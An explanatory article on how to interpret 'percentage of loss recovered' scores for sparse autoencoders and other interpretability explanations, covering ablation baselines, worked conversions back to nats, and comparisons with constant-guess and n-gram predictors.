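# How to read "percentage of loss recovered" figures in interpretability against meaningful baselines

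## What "percentage of loss recovered" measures

Percentage of loss recovered measures how well an explanation of part of a language model preserves that part's contribution to the model's predictions. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, replace the part with the explanation and test how well the model predicts text. A score of 100% means the model predicts as well as it did before the replacement, while 0% means it does no better than it would with the part disabled.

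High scores are common, and they can be hard to reconcile with other measurements of the same thing. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that an autoencoder built at OpenAI for GPT-4 scored 98.2%, which suggests that almost nothing went missing. Yet the paper also reports that substituting the autoencoder into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

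### Loss, in nats

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each step assigns a probability to every possible next token. The cross-entropy loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural.

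Suppose a text begins "The cat" and continues "sat down", and the model gives "sat" a probability of 0.5 and then "down" a probability of 0.1. The two losses are −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 and −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30, which average to 1.50 nats. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is e^(−1.50) ≈ 0.22, so a model that gave the right token a probability of 22% every time would have the same loss. Lower loss is better, and small differences matter because an extra 0.1 nats reduces this geometric mean by about 10% of its value, whatever the starting loss.

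Real losses are higher than in this toy case. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 4.54 nats for Pythia-70M, a small open model, and 2.97 nats for Pythia-6.9B, which is from the same family and has roughly a hundred times as many parameters. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 1.1% and 5.1%. No model reaches zero loss on ordinary text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.

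### Running a model with the explanation inside it

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, represents each token as a vector of numbers, called an activation, which each layer reads and updates in turn. An explanation of some site in the model (the output of layer 12, say) is a claim about what in that vector matters. To test the claim, a researcher runs the model as usual up to the site, replaces the real activation with the version the explanation provides, and runs the remaining layers. The loss of this substituted model on the same text is the substituted loss. If the explanation left out something the later layers needed, the substituted loss is higher than the original loss, and the difference is the remaining gap.

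In recent work the explanation is very often a sparse autoencoder (SAE), because single neurons make poor units of explanation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An SAE is meant to re-express the activation as a sum of a few "features" that are easier to interpret. One feature in the paper fired mostly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active.

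The SAE itself is a small network with two steps. In the standard design, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set it out, an encoder multiplies the activation x by a learned matrix, adds a constant and turns every negative result into zero. This gives a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero. A decoder then multiplies each strength by that feature's own direction and adds everything up, along with a constant vector, to produce the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

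$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term rewards accuracy. The second charges for every bit of feature strength, and this charge is what keeps the list sparse.

The sparsity penalty also makes the reconstruction worse. Suppose a single feature has a correct strength of 1 and the penalty's weight λ is 1. The SAE then minimises (1 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = 1/2, so it gives the feature half its true strength even though it could have reconstructed it perfectly. Gao and colleagues avoid this bias by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest features. But an SAE that can use only a few features at a time will normally still leave out part of the activation.

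The SAE is trained to copy activations, not to predict the next token. A copy can be close in squared distance and still miss the directions that later layers use, so researchers check the reconstruction separately by substituting it into the model and measuring the loss.

### Why researchers wanted a percentage

Some papers report the remaining gap in loss directly. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, replacing activations with a standard SAE's reconstructions adds 0.159 nats to the loss of Pythia-160M and 0.238 nats to that of Pythia-6.9B. A gap like 0.238 is hard to judge by itself. The ideal gap is zero, but there is no natural worst value to compare it with, because the loss grows without limit as the probability the model gives the correct token approaches zero. Gaps are also hard to compare across components, because even a terrible explanation of a component produces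 a tiny gap if the model barely uses that component.

Gao and colleagues also find raw loss numbers difficult to interpret as a measure of how good an SAE is in absolute terms. Bricken and colleagues wanted to know how much of the model their interpretation explained, which they called the question they were least able to answer. Expressing that amount as a percentage requires a loss for each end of the scale. The original model's loss is the natural choice for 100%. For 0%, researchers need the loss from a run in which the site gives the later layers no useful information.

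### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation means replacing an activation with an uninformative value. A transformer has no blank value for a component's output, so, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, anyone who removes a component has to put something in its place. Three replacement values are common.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. It is the easiest ablation to run, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which uses it in its main experiments, concedes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. The later layers may never have received such an input in training, and their response to it is unpredictable.

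Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's activation on a different input. Both keep the model closer to its normal operating conditions, but they remove less information. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), they delete the information that varies across the reference inputs and preserve whatever is constant. For example, if every reference input is an English sentence, the average activation can still indicate to later layers that the input is English.

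The choice of replacement values can matter a lot or very little, depending on the experiment. When *Through the Looking Glass* removed only the components its method had identified as necessary for a prediction, the results of the three ablations were within seven points of each other. When it kept those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled values. These figures measure how often predictions survived rather than loss, but they suggest how much the replacement values can affect results. Researchers disagree about which values should set the 0% mark.

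### The formula

Rajamanoharan and colleagues use zero ablation and define the loss recovered by an SAE as

$$1 - \frac{CE(\hat{x} \circ f) - CE(\mathrm{Id})}{CE(\zeta) - CE(\mathrm{Id})}$$

CE(·) is the model's average cross-entropy loss when the function in the brackets acts on the activation at the chosen site. Id is the identity function, which leaves the activation unchanged, so CE(Id) is the original loss. The composite x̂ ∘ f encodes the activation and then decodes it, which gives the substituted loss. The function ζ always returns zeros, which gives the floor loss that counts as 0%. The score is one minus the fraction of the gap between the floor loss and the original loss that remains after the substitution.

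Computing the metric takes three passes through the model over the same text, one for each loss, which is how *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) explains it. Many papers use a shorter, algebraically equivalent form, (floor loss − substituted loss) / (floor loss − original loss). *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) calls the same quantity the "CE loss score".

Suppose the original loss is 3.0 nats and the floor loss is 8.0 nats, so the scale spans 5 nats.

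| Substituted loss (nats) | Remaining gap (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| 3.1 | 0.1 | 98% |
| 8.0 | 5.0 | 0% |
| 8.5 | 5.5 | −10% |
| 2.9 | −0.1 | 102% |

An SAE that reconstructs every activation perfectly gets 100%, and one that only ever outputs zeros gets 0%. A negative score means that the later layers did worse with the explanation's output than they would have done with zeros, since a misleading vector can raise the loss more than a zero vector does. A score can also exceed 100% if the reconstruction's errors happen to lower the loss on the text being tested. The score can fall outside the 0–100% range because it is a position on a line through two reference losses, not strictly a share of anything.

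Dividing also cancels the units, so the percentage is the same whether the loss is measured in bits or nats. But the absolute size of the gap can't be recovered from the percentage alone. A score of 98% could mean a gap of 0.1 nats on a 5-nat scale or 0.01 nats on a half-nat scale.

### From causal scrubbing to a benchmark default

The metric is older than its use on SAEs. In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, set out to replace the ad hoc ways in which interpretability researchers judged their explanations. The method takes a precise hypothesis about which parts of a network compute what, then swaps activations between inputs in every way that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. Suppose the hypothesis is that one component only checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. Then its activation on the input (5,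 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4). If the hypothesis is right, the swaps should not change the loss.

The team reported results as a percentage of loss recovered and used that figure to guide its work. One test case was induction heads, components that notice a repeated sequence and predict that it will continue as it did last time. For this test, 0% was the loss when the induction heads ran on unrelated text (a resample ablation). The standard account of how these heads work recovered 35%. Revisions raised the figure to 62%, 76% and then 91%, but the team found the 91% version too vague and moved on to a more specific hypothesis that scored 86%. A vaguer hypothesis rules out less, so the swapping disrupts less, and the score can rise without any gain in understanding.

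A year later, Bricken and colleagues applied a similar ratio to SAEs, with zero ablation as the floor. Their model was a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The SAE they studied most, with 4,096 features, recovered 79% of the loss reduction that the neurons provided, and a much larger one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. They told readers to take these numbers "with a significant grain of salt". They expected a long tail of rarer features, so that each further point of loss would take more features to explain than the last. Recovering 79% of the loss reduction would then mean understanding much less than 79% of the layer. They still thought the number measured something real, because individual features affected predictions in the ways their interpretations implied.

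Rajamanoharan and colleagues took the metric from the Anthropic work and used it for a second purpose, comparing SAE designs. They plotted loss recovered against the average number of active features on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The percentage is more reliable for this purpose because two SAEs at the same site of the same model, tested on the same text, share an original loss and a floor loss. Ranking them by percentage therefore gives the same order as ranking them by substituted loss. The floor matters only when someone reads the percentage on its own or compares it with one from another site or model.

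A plot of loss recovered also has to show the number of active features, because loss recovered is easy to maximize by itself. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, includes a baseline made with principal component analysis, a classical method of re-expressing data along new axes. The baseline reconstructs activations perfectly, but it uses about as many components at once as the model has dimensions, so it is no sparser than the original activations. *SAEBench* includes loss recovered among its core metrics and by default measures it on 3,200 sequences of web text, each 128 tokens long.

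By 2026, that suite had become "the standard benchmark for SAE evaluation", according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026). They trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million activations and found that loss recovered was generally very close to its final level by 25 or 50 million. However, in one set of runs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, only 29% of the features at 50 million activations strictly matched those of the SAE trained on the full data.

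*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) uses the same zero-ablation formula to test a compressed kind of SAE. On the open model Qwen2.5-3B, the most compressed version stores 293 times fewer decoder values than an ordinary SAE, and its loss recovered is 84% of the ordinary SAE's. Because that 84% is a percentage of another percentage, a reader would need the ordinary SAE's own score, the original loss and the loss under zero ablation to convert it to nats.

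## Turning the percentage back into losses and checking its floor

A loss-recovered score comes from dividing the remaining gap by the distance between the floor loss and the original loss. Multiplying by that distance undoes the division:

$$\text{remaining gap} = (1 - \text{score}) \times (\text{floor loss} - \text{original loss})$$

The substituted loss is then the original loss plus the gap.

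Rajamanoharan and colleagues inserted a standard SAE into Gemma-7B, an open Google model, at layer 13 of the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and updates. They report a score of 97.66%, an original loss of 2.5426 nats and a zero-ablation loss of 30.3588 nats, so the scale spans 27.8162 nats. The missing 2.34% is 0.65 nats, which raises the loss to about 3.19 with the SAE in place. The typical probability of the correct token therefore falls from 7.9% to 4.1%, about half its original value, even though the score is nearly 98%.

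To make this conversion, a reader needs three things from a paper:

- the score, preferably to two decimal places
- the original loss on the test text
- the floor loss on the same text, with a note of which ablation produced it

If the paper also prints the substituted loss, subtracting the original loss from it gives the gap directly. Decimal places in the score matter because the scale can be long. On the 27.8-nat scale above, one percentage point is 0.28 nats, so a score rounded to 98% could mean any gap between 0.42 and 0.70 nats. When a paper leaves out the floor loss but the model and the test text are public, a reader can measure it by running the model once with the site ablated.

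### One gap on three scales

Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats, an SAE raises it to 3, and zero ablation raises it to 13. The SAE adds 1 nat of loss and zero ablation adds 11, so the score is 1 − 1/11, or about 91%. Using a more damaging ablation as the floor would raise the score, even with the same model and SAE.

| Floor loss (nats) | Length of scale (nats) | Remaining gap (nats) | Loss recovered |
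|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 11 | 1 | 91% |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 50% |

In every row, the typical probability of the correct token drops from 13.5% to 5.0%. Whether that counts as 91% or 50% recovered depends entirely on the floor, which is the worst-case loss, so the floor should be checked at least as carefully as the score.

### Why zeroing the residual stream gives such a high floor

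The residual stream carries everything the model has computed about the text so far, so replacing it with zeros removes all of that. The effect is easiest to follow at the last layer, where the only step left is to turn the vector into one score per token in the vocabulary. A vector of zeros gives every token the same score, so the model assigns them all equal probability. The loss of this uniform guess is the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size. Gemma-7B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and ln 256,000 ≈ 12.45. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report the same floor, 12.45 nats, for the residual stream at layer 27, Gemma-7B's last.

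The floor is even higher earlier in the model, at 16.15 nats for layer 6, 30.36 for layer 13 and 19.59 for layer 20. A model can only do worse than a uniform guess by being confident about the wrong tokens. At 30.36 nats, the typical probability of the correct token is below one in ten trillion, against about one in 256,000 for the uniform guess. This is probably because the remaining layers turn the unfamiliar zeros into extreme predictions. The same thing happens in Pythia-2.8B, where the five residual-stream floors run from 10.46 to 27.87 nats, compared with 10.8 for a uniform guess over its vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens.

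This also makes vocabulary size a poor substitute for a missing floor. Using 12.45 nats instead of 30.36 for the layer-13 SAE would put its gap at 0.23 nats, about a third of the true figure.

Smaller components have much lower floors. Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, so zeroing one leaves everything else in the stream. Zeroing the layer-13 MLP in Gemma-7B raises the loss by only 0.045 nats. The table shows some of the standard SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on Gemma-7B. The model's original loss is 2.5426 nats in every row.

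| Site | Floor loss (nats) | Remaining gap (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 30.36 | 0.652 | 97.7% |
| MLP, layer 27 | 26.11 | 1.166 | 95.1% |
| Attention, layer 20 | 2.573 | 0.0051 | 83.0% |
| Attention, layer 13 | 2.557 | 0.0055 | 60.8% |
| MLP, layer 13 | 2.588 | 0.0221 | 51.0% |

The two SAEs with the highest scores damage the model's predictions by far the most. The layer-27 MLP also has a high floor, so high floors aren't unique to the residual stream.

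The 51% in the last row is accurate. That SAE loses about half of its MLP's reduction in loss, but the MLP reduces the loss very little to begin with. When the total reduction is this small, tiny differences in loss also produce large differences in the percentage. Two of the paper's Gated SAEs for the layer-13 attention block scored 76.6% and 63.8%, although their losses differed by only 0.0018 nats.

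### Mean ablation as the floor

The obvious fix for an extreme floor is a less extreme ablation. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask scored ten SAEs against both zero and mean ablation. Eight sit in the residual stream of GPT-2 small, before layer 8 of 12, and the other two sit before layer 3 of Pythia-410M. The last column below is calculated from their scores.

| Model | SAE features | Score, zero floor | Score, mean floor | Mean scale as a share of zero scale |
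|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 91.5% | 87.6% | 0.69 |
| GPT-2 small | 1,536 | 94.2% | 91.5% | 0.68 |
| GPT-2 small | 3,072 | 95.5% | 93.7% | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 small | 6,144 | 96.5% | 94.9% | 0.69 |
| GPT-2 small | 12,288 | 97.1% | 95.8% | 0.69 |
| GPT-2 small | 24,576 | 97.5% | 96.3% | 0.68 |
| GPT-2 small | 49,152 | 97.8% | 96.7% | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 small | 98,304 | 98.0% | 97.0% | 0.67 |
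| Pythia-410M | 8,192 | 97.7% | 97.2% | 0.82 |
| Pythia-410M | 16,384 | 98.3% | 97.9% | 0.81 |

The calculation works because an SAE's gap in nats is the same on both scales. If that gap is 2.0% of the zero scale and 3.0% of the mean scale, the mean scale must be two-thirds as long as the zero scale. All eight GPT-2 SAEs give nearly the same ratio because they share both floors, and the small differences come from rounding. Pythia-410M gives a different ratio, so there is no standard factor for converting scores from one floor to the other. Calculating the gap itself also requires the length of at least one scale in nats, because scores of 98.0% and 97.0% are compatible with a gap of any size.

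Switching to the mean as the baseline makes the unrecovered share of the loss about 1.5 times as large for GPT-2, but the scores still look high because the baseline loss at these sites, though lower, is still high.

The difference can be bigger for an MLP. One SAE that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on the layer-6 MLP of Gemma-7B had an average of only 0.2 features active per token, so on most tokens it output only its constant vector. It still scored 42% against zero ablation. Much of that score must come from supplying a reasonable constant in place of zeros. If that SAE's loss were used as the floor, another SAE at the same site would drop from 75% to 57%.

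### Resample and optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways ablation can raise the loss. It deletes information that later layers need, and it can also give them false information, which the paper calls spoofing. Resample ablation seems likely to spoof, because later layers may respond as if the model had been given the input that the replacement activation came from. Zero ablation can spoof too. The floor is supposed to measure the model's loss without the component, so any loss from spoofing makes the floor too high.

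Their alternative replaces the activation with the single constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[ L\big(M(X; a),\, M(X)\big) \right]$$

M(X) is the model's normal output on an input X, M(X; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. There is no formula for a\*, so Li and Janson start from the mean activation and improve it by gradient descent.

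No ablation that ignores the input can give a lower loss than inserting the best constant. Zero and mean ablation each insert a constant, so neither can do better. Resample ablation inserts a random value unrelated to the input, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from many constants, none of which is lower than the loss from the best one.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated attention heads and MLPs one at a time. For the median component, the loss increase under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the increase under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. So on this task, most of the loss increase from the usual methods came from spoofing.

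If the loss-recovered scale shrank by as much as the zero-ablation figure suggests, a score of 90% would become 10%, because the remaining gap would be a tenth of the old scale but nine-tenths of the new one. This is only an illustration, since Li and Janson measured departure from the model's own predictions on one narrow task, whereas loss recovered uses the actual next token in ordinary text. To apply their method to loss recovered, a researcher would need to choose the constant that minimises next-token loss.

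Optimal ablation is the strongest candidate for the 0% mark, because it is the only one of the four methods that doesn't make the loss at the floor higher than necessary. That loss can still be high. If the whole residual stream is fixed at one constant, the model makes the same prediction at every position, which can at best match the overall frequency of each token. Optimal ablation also requires an optimisation run for every site, while zero ablation takes a single pass.

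### The exchange over the Gated SAE paper

Conmy (2023), in *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, called zero ablation a "really weak" floor and concluded that an SAE should recover more than 90% of the loss. Conmy was one of two lead authors on the Gated SAE paper, which used the same floor four months later.

When Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that paper on the AI Alignment Forum in April 2024, a commenter named leogao, who mentioned doing related work at OpenAI, asked why they had chosen zero ablation as the baseline. In leogao's experiments, zero ablation had completely destroyed the loss, so it was unclear how much 90% recovered meant. leogao wrote that GPT-2 would probably recover 90% of GPT-4's loss on this measure, even though it explains only a tiny fraction of what GPT-4 can do, and proposed measuring the damage in training compute instead.

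The GPT-2 figure was a guess, but the arithmetic shows why it's plausible. On Gemma-7B's layer-13 scale, any loss below 5.32 nats scores at least 90%. A loss of 5.32 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 0.5% for the correct token, compared with 7.9% for the original model.

Two of the paper's authors replied. Neel Nanda called zero ablation "pretty sketchy" and said he preferred mean ablation, especially for the residual stream. But he thought the issue was irrelevant to the paper, because it only compared Gated SAEs with ordinary ones and a different floor would just rescale the scores. Conmy said they had used zero ablation mostly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work, and also because it was a little easier to explain than mean ablation, which requires researchers to specify what data the mean comes from. He objected to the compute measure mainly because of the resources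 it would take, and said an updated version of the paper would list all the losses so that readers could scale them however they liked.

Continuity is a fair reason to keep reporting an old measure, but it doesn't make the percentage more meaningful. Publishing the losses was the more useful response, and it lets readers check Nanda's claim about rankings.

### When rankings survive a change of floor

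Nanda was right about the comparison the paper made, because SAEs at the same site share both reference losses. Changing the floor doesn't change their ranking, as long as the new floor is higher than the model's original loss.

That condition can fail. At the layer-27 attention site in Gemma-7B, an SAE with almost no active features lowered the loss from 2.5426 to 2.4291 nats and scored 121%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced the anomaly to the text they used, which differed from Gemma's own training data. On that text, replacing the site's output with its mean improved the model's predictions. If 2.4291 nats became the floor, the ranking would reverse, with an SAE at a loss of 2.3971 scoring −28% and a worse one at 2.5117 scoring 73%.

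Ranking sites by this percentage is unreliable even within the residual stream of one model. In Pythia-2.8B, a Gated SAE at layer 28 scored 97.6% and one at layer 20 scored 95.1%. The layer-28 SAE scored higher even though it added more loss (0.63 nats versus 0.42), because its floor was 27.87 nats, compared with 10.46 at layer 20.

Averaging over sites causes the same problem. Suppose one SAE design beats another by 0.1 nats on Gemma-7B's layer-13 residual stream but loses to it by 0.001 nats on the layer-13 attention block. The first difference is 0.4 percentage points of loss recovered and the second is about 7, so the second design gets the higher average even though its advantage in nats is a hundredth as large. Some of this is unavoidable because, as leogao pointed out later in the exchange, different parts of a model carry information of different importance, which complicates any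 score based on reconstruction. But if a paper reports the losses for each site, readers can at least see how each one affects the average.

Models with nearly equal percentages can also have very different gaps. A Gated SAE at layer 13 of Gemma-7B scored 98.3% with a gap of 0.47 nats, while one at layer 12 of Pythia-2.8B scored 98.2% with a gap of 0.16 nats. The two models tokenize text differently, so their losses per token aren't strictly comparable either, but a reader couldn't infer the roughly threefold difference from the percentages.

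Mixing floors can reverse a ranking even at a single site. In Bussmann and Leask's table, the GPT-2 SAE with 24,576 features scores 97.5% against zero ablation, and the one with 98,304 features scores 97.0% against mean ablation. A reader who found those two figures in separate papers would pick the smaller SAE, although the larger one scores higher when both are measured against the same floor, whichever floor is used.

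### Similar names for different formulas

Papers can differ in more than the floor. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, reports a "patched loss score" that leaves ablation out altogether:

$$1 - \frac{\text{substituted loss} - \text{original loss}}{\text{original loss}} = 2 - \frac{\text{substituted loss}}{\text{original loss}}$$

This formula gives 0% when the loss doubles, so its implicit floor is twice the original loss. For the model whose loss rose from 2 to 3 nats, the floor is 4 nats and the score is 50%, compared with 91% using the zero-ablation floor of 13. The Gemma-7B SAE that scored 97.7% at the start of this section would score 74%.

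According to the log, its numbers should not be compared with ablation-based ones, and the difference is large enough to matter. One of its SAEs, with eight active features in the middle of Pythia-410M, scored 0.235, which means a 76.5% increase in loss. The 95% interval for the score runs from 0.05 to 0.38, so the figure is rough. This formula is easier to invert, because the gap is (1 − score) × original loss and you don't need to measure a floor. Its drawback is that the same gap scores higher in a weaker model, because the formula divides by the original loss. A gap of 0.2 nats scores 90% in a model with an original loss of 2 nats and 95% in one with an original loss of 4.

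"Explained variance", a common measure of how closely an SAE copies the activations, also refers to more than one formula, as the forum post *PSA* points out. *PSA* prefers the version that divides the variance of the errors by the variance of the data to get the unexplained share. The version it found in SAEBench and in SAELens, a software package for SAEs, gives more weight to activations close to the mean.

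## Comparing with predictors that explain nothing

A percentage of loss recovered is easier to judge next to the score of a predictor that knows nothing about the model. The simplest one ignores its input and gives the same probabilities every time. If outcome i makes up a fraction fᵢ of the data and the predictor always gives it probability qᵢ, its average loss is −Σ fᵢ ln qᵢ. This is smallest when every qᵢ equals fᵢ, so the best constant predictor just repeats the base rates, and its loss is

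$$-\sum_i f_i \ln f_i$$

Anyone who knows how often each outcome occurs can compute the loss of a constant guess and put it through the loss-recovered formula, using the same floor loss and original loss as for the explanation. An explanation that scores below the constant guess needs other evidence in its favour.

### A parenthesis checker that lost to a constant guess

One test of causal scrubbing used a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. For example, "(()())" is balanced, but "())(" is not, because its third character closes a parenthesis that nothing opened. On the random strings used in the experiments, the model had 99.99% accuracy and a loss of 0.0003 nats.

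The researchers believed that the model runs two tests. A count test checks that the string has as many opening as closing parentheses. A horizon test checks that no stretch running to the end of the string has more opening than closing parentheses. Based on earlier work, they attributed the count test to two attention heads and the horizon test to a third.

Their basic hypothesis was that only these three heads matter to the final step. To test this, they replaced each count head's output with its output on another string that had the same count result, and did the equivalent for the horizon head. Everything else feeding the final step came from a random string. The loss rose to 0.52 nats, which they reported as 88% recovered. When they added the claim that the count heads also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis, the loss fell to 0.30 nats and the score rose to 93%.

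The most detailed hypothesis also covered how the heads get their information. Under this hypothesis, an early head computes the proportion of opening parentheses from each position to the end of the string, later layers turn these proportions into a pass or fail at each position, and the horizon head detects any failure. The test took the horizon head's input at each position from a different string. With all the claims combined, the loss was 1.22 nats.

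One of the researchers later pointed out in a comment that a constant guess does better than the detailed hypothesis. Since 26% of the strings were balanced, always assigning a 26% probability to "balanced" gives a loss of −(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) ≈ 0.573 nats, less than half the hypothesis's 1.22. The comment gives the hypothesis's score as both 80% and 72%, but 72% is the figure that matches the raw losses, since 1 − (1.22 − 0.0003)/(4.30 − 0.0003) ≈ 0.72. On the same scale, the constant guess scores 87%.

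| Predictor | Loss (nats) | Loss recovered | Accuracy | Score with constant guess as 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Basic hypothesis plus first-parenthesis check | 0.30 | 93% | 91% | 48% |
| Basic hypothesis | 0.52 | 88% | 88% | 9% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 87% | 74% | 0% |
| Most detailed hypothesis | 1.22 | 72% | 82% | −113% |
| Shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% | −651% |

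The last column and the constant guess's row are calculated from the published losses and the base rate. The basic hypothesis barely beats the constant guess, given the standard error of 0.04 in its loss. Only the 93% version clearly beats the constant guess, and it still closes less than half the gap in loss between that guess and the original model.

### Why the floor was so high

The floor loss came from shuffling the model's outputs among the strings. Shuffling leaves the model as confident as before but makes it wrong about 38% of the time. Almost all of the 4.30 nats comes from those wrong answers, so the loss on each is about 11 nats, equivalent to giving the correct label a probability of about one in 70,000. The constant guess has a loss of at most 1.35 nats on any string.

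The detailed hypothesis had a milder version of the same problem. A failure at one position is enough for the horizon head to classify the whole string as unbalanced, so drawing every position from a different string created up to 40 chances of a false alarm. In the first version of this test, before the team refined its account of the early head, the loss on balanced strings was 3.61 nats. These strings made up about a quarter of the data but contributed nearly all of that version's overall loss of 0.97.

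Redwood Research knew that shuffling gives a higher loss than a calibrated guess with no information, but chose shuffling because the team wanted to explain why the model makes its guesses. Someone with no idea how the model works could only propose that its outputs are unrelated to its inputs, and causal scrubbing tests that proposal by shuffling. The team also called the percentage "not very meaningful as a fraction" and treated it as an aid for comparing losses. Still, nobody could tell from "72%" alone that a constant guess would have done better. Some months after the work came out, one of the researchers wrote that their biggest regret about it was thinking they knew how to interpret these numbers.

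### Refitting the confidence

The researcher who made the comparison still thought the detailed explanation was informative. Causal scrubbing inserts real activations from other strings, so the activations vary as much as usual and the model stays very confident. If the explanation had preserved nothing, that confidence would have pushed the loss towards 4.30. The accuracies in the table support this argument, because the scrubbed model was right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

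The comment suggests checking this by refitting the model's confidence before scoring it. If s is the scrubbed model's output for a string, the refitted probability that the string is balanced is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as + b)}}$$

with a and b chosen to minimise the loss. Setting a to zero gives a constant guess, so the refitted predictor can't do worse than a constant on the strings used for fitting. If it also does better on new strings, the scrubbed model's outputs must contain information about the right answer. Shuffled outputs contain none, so refitting would bring the floor down to about 0.573.

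The commenter expected the refitted model to beat the constant guess by a lot but gave no result. A cruder version of the test needs only the published accuracy of 82%. If you keep the scrubbed model's yes-or-no answers but replace its confidence in each one with 82%, the loss is −(0.82 ln 0.82 + 0.18 ln 0.18) ≈ 0.47 nats, which is 0.10 better than the constant guess. So the commenter was right that information survived, though this version closes only 18% of the gap in loss between the constant guess and the original model. A full refit could do better by using the differences in confidence between strings.

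Passing this test would show that the explanation preserves information about the answer, but not that it accounts for the original model's near-certainty, because the refit replaces the scrubbed model's confidence. Explaining a loss of 0.0003 requires explaining that near-certainty too, so both the raw and the refitted loss are worth reporting. Another commenter replied that researchers may use measures on which their explanation does worse than a constant guess, but shouldn't expect anyone else to care about the numbers without extensive justification. Reporting the refitted loss would provide part of that justification.

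### Unigram and n-gram predictors for text

For a language model, the best constant predictor is a unigram model, which gives each token its overall frequency whatever came before. A bigram model also looks at the previous token, and an n-gram model looks at the previous n − 1. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, writes such rules as a ratio of counts from the training data:

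$$p(t \mid C) = \frac{\#\{C\,t\}}{\#\{C\,*\}}$$

The numerator is the number of times token t follows context C, and the denominator is the number of times any token follows C. If "the cat" occurs 200 times and "sat" follows it 30 times, the trigram probability of "sat" is 15%. An empty context gives the unigram model.

The predictor's loss is the average of −ln p(t | C) over the evaluation text, with p estimated from counts in the training text and the same tokenizer as the language model. The counts shouldn't come from the evaluation text because most long contexts occur there only once, so an n-gram model with a long context would assign probability 1 to nearly every next token.

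Raw counts also give a probability of zero to any token that never followed the context in training, and a single such token makes the loss infinite. Nguyen avoids a similar problem by using a bounded measure of distance between predictions. A loss calculation needs smoothing instead, and the simplest kind blends several orders:

$$p = \lambda_3\, p_{\text{trigram}} + \lambda_2\, p_{\text{bigram}} + \lambda_1\, p_{\text{unigram}} + \lambda_0 / V$$

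V is the vocabulary size, and the weights add up to one. Researchers choose the weights using a third piece of text. The last term gives every token some probability.

Kneser–Ney smoothing is a stronger baseline. *Progress and Tradeoffs in Neural Language Models* (2018) describes it as the accepted state of the art before neural models. On the Penn Treebank, a standard test corpus, its perplexity was 2.5 times that of the best neural models of the time. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so Kneser–Ney's loss was higher by ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92 nats per word.

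N-gram counts for large corpora are now fairly easy to get. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) computes n-gram probabilities for n from 1 to 5 from each model's own training data, using infini-gram, a tool that returns how often any sequence occurs in a corpus. The paper counts words because its models use different tokenizers, but a comparison with one model's loss should count that model's tokens. For unseen sequences, it uses "Stupid Backoff", which falls back on shorter contexts but produces scores that don't add up to one. Those scores are fine for measuring correlations, but they have to be normalised before they can be used to calculate a proper loss.

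### Dmitry's koan

The forum essay *Dmitry's Koan* argues that "there is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." Its main example is a scale that runs from the loss of a transformer with random weights to the loss of one of Meta's large Llama models. The essay says that n-grams of up to three or four tokens explain almost all of that difference. By this measure, an n-gram model would be an excellent explanation of Llama, even though it is only a table of counts of short token sequences, runs on an ordinary personal computer with no learning, and has a worse loss than GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model.

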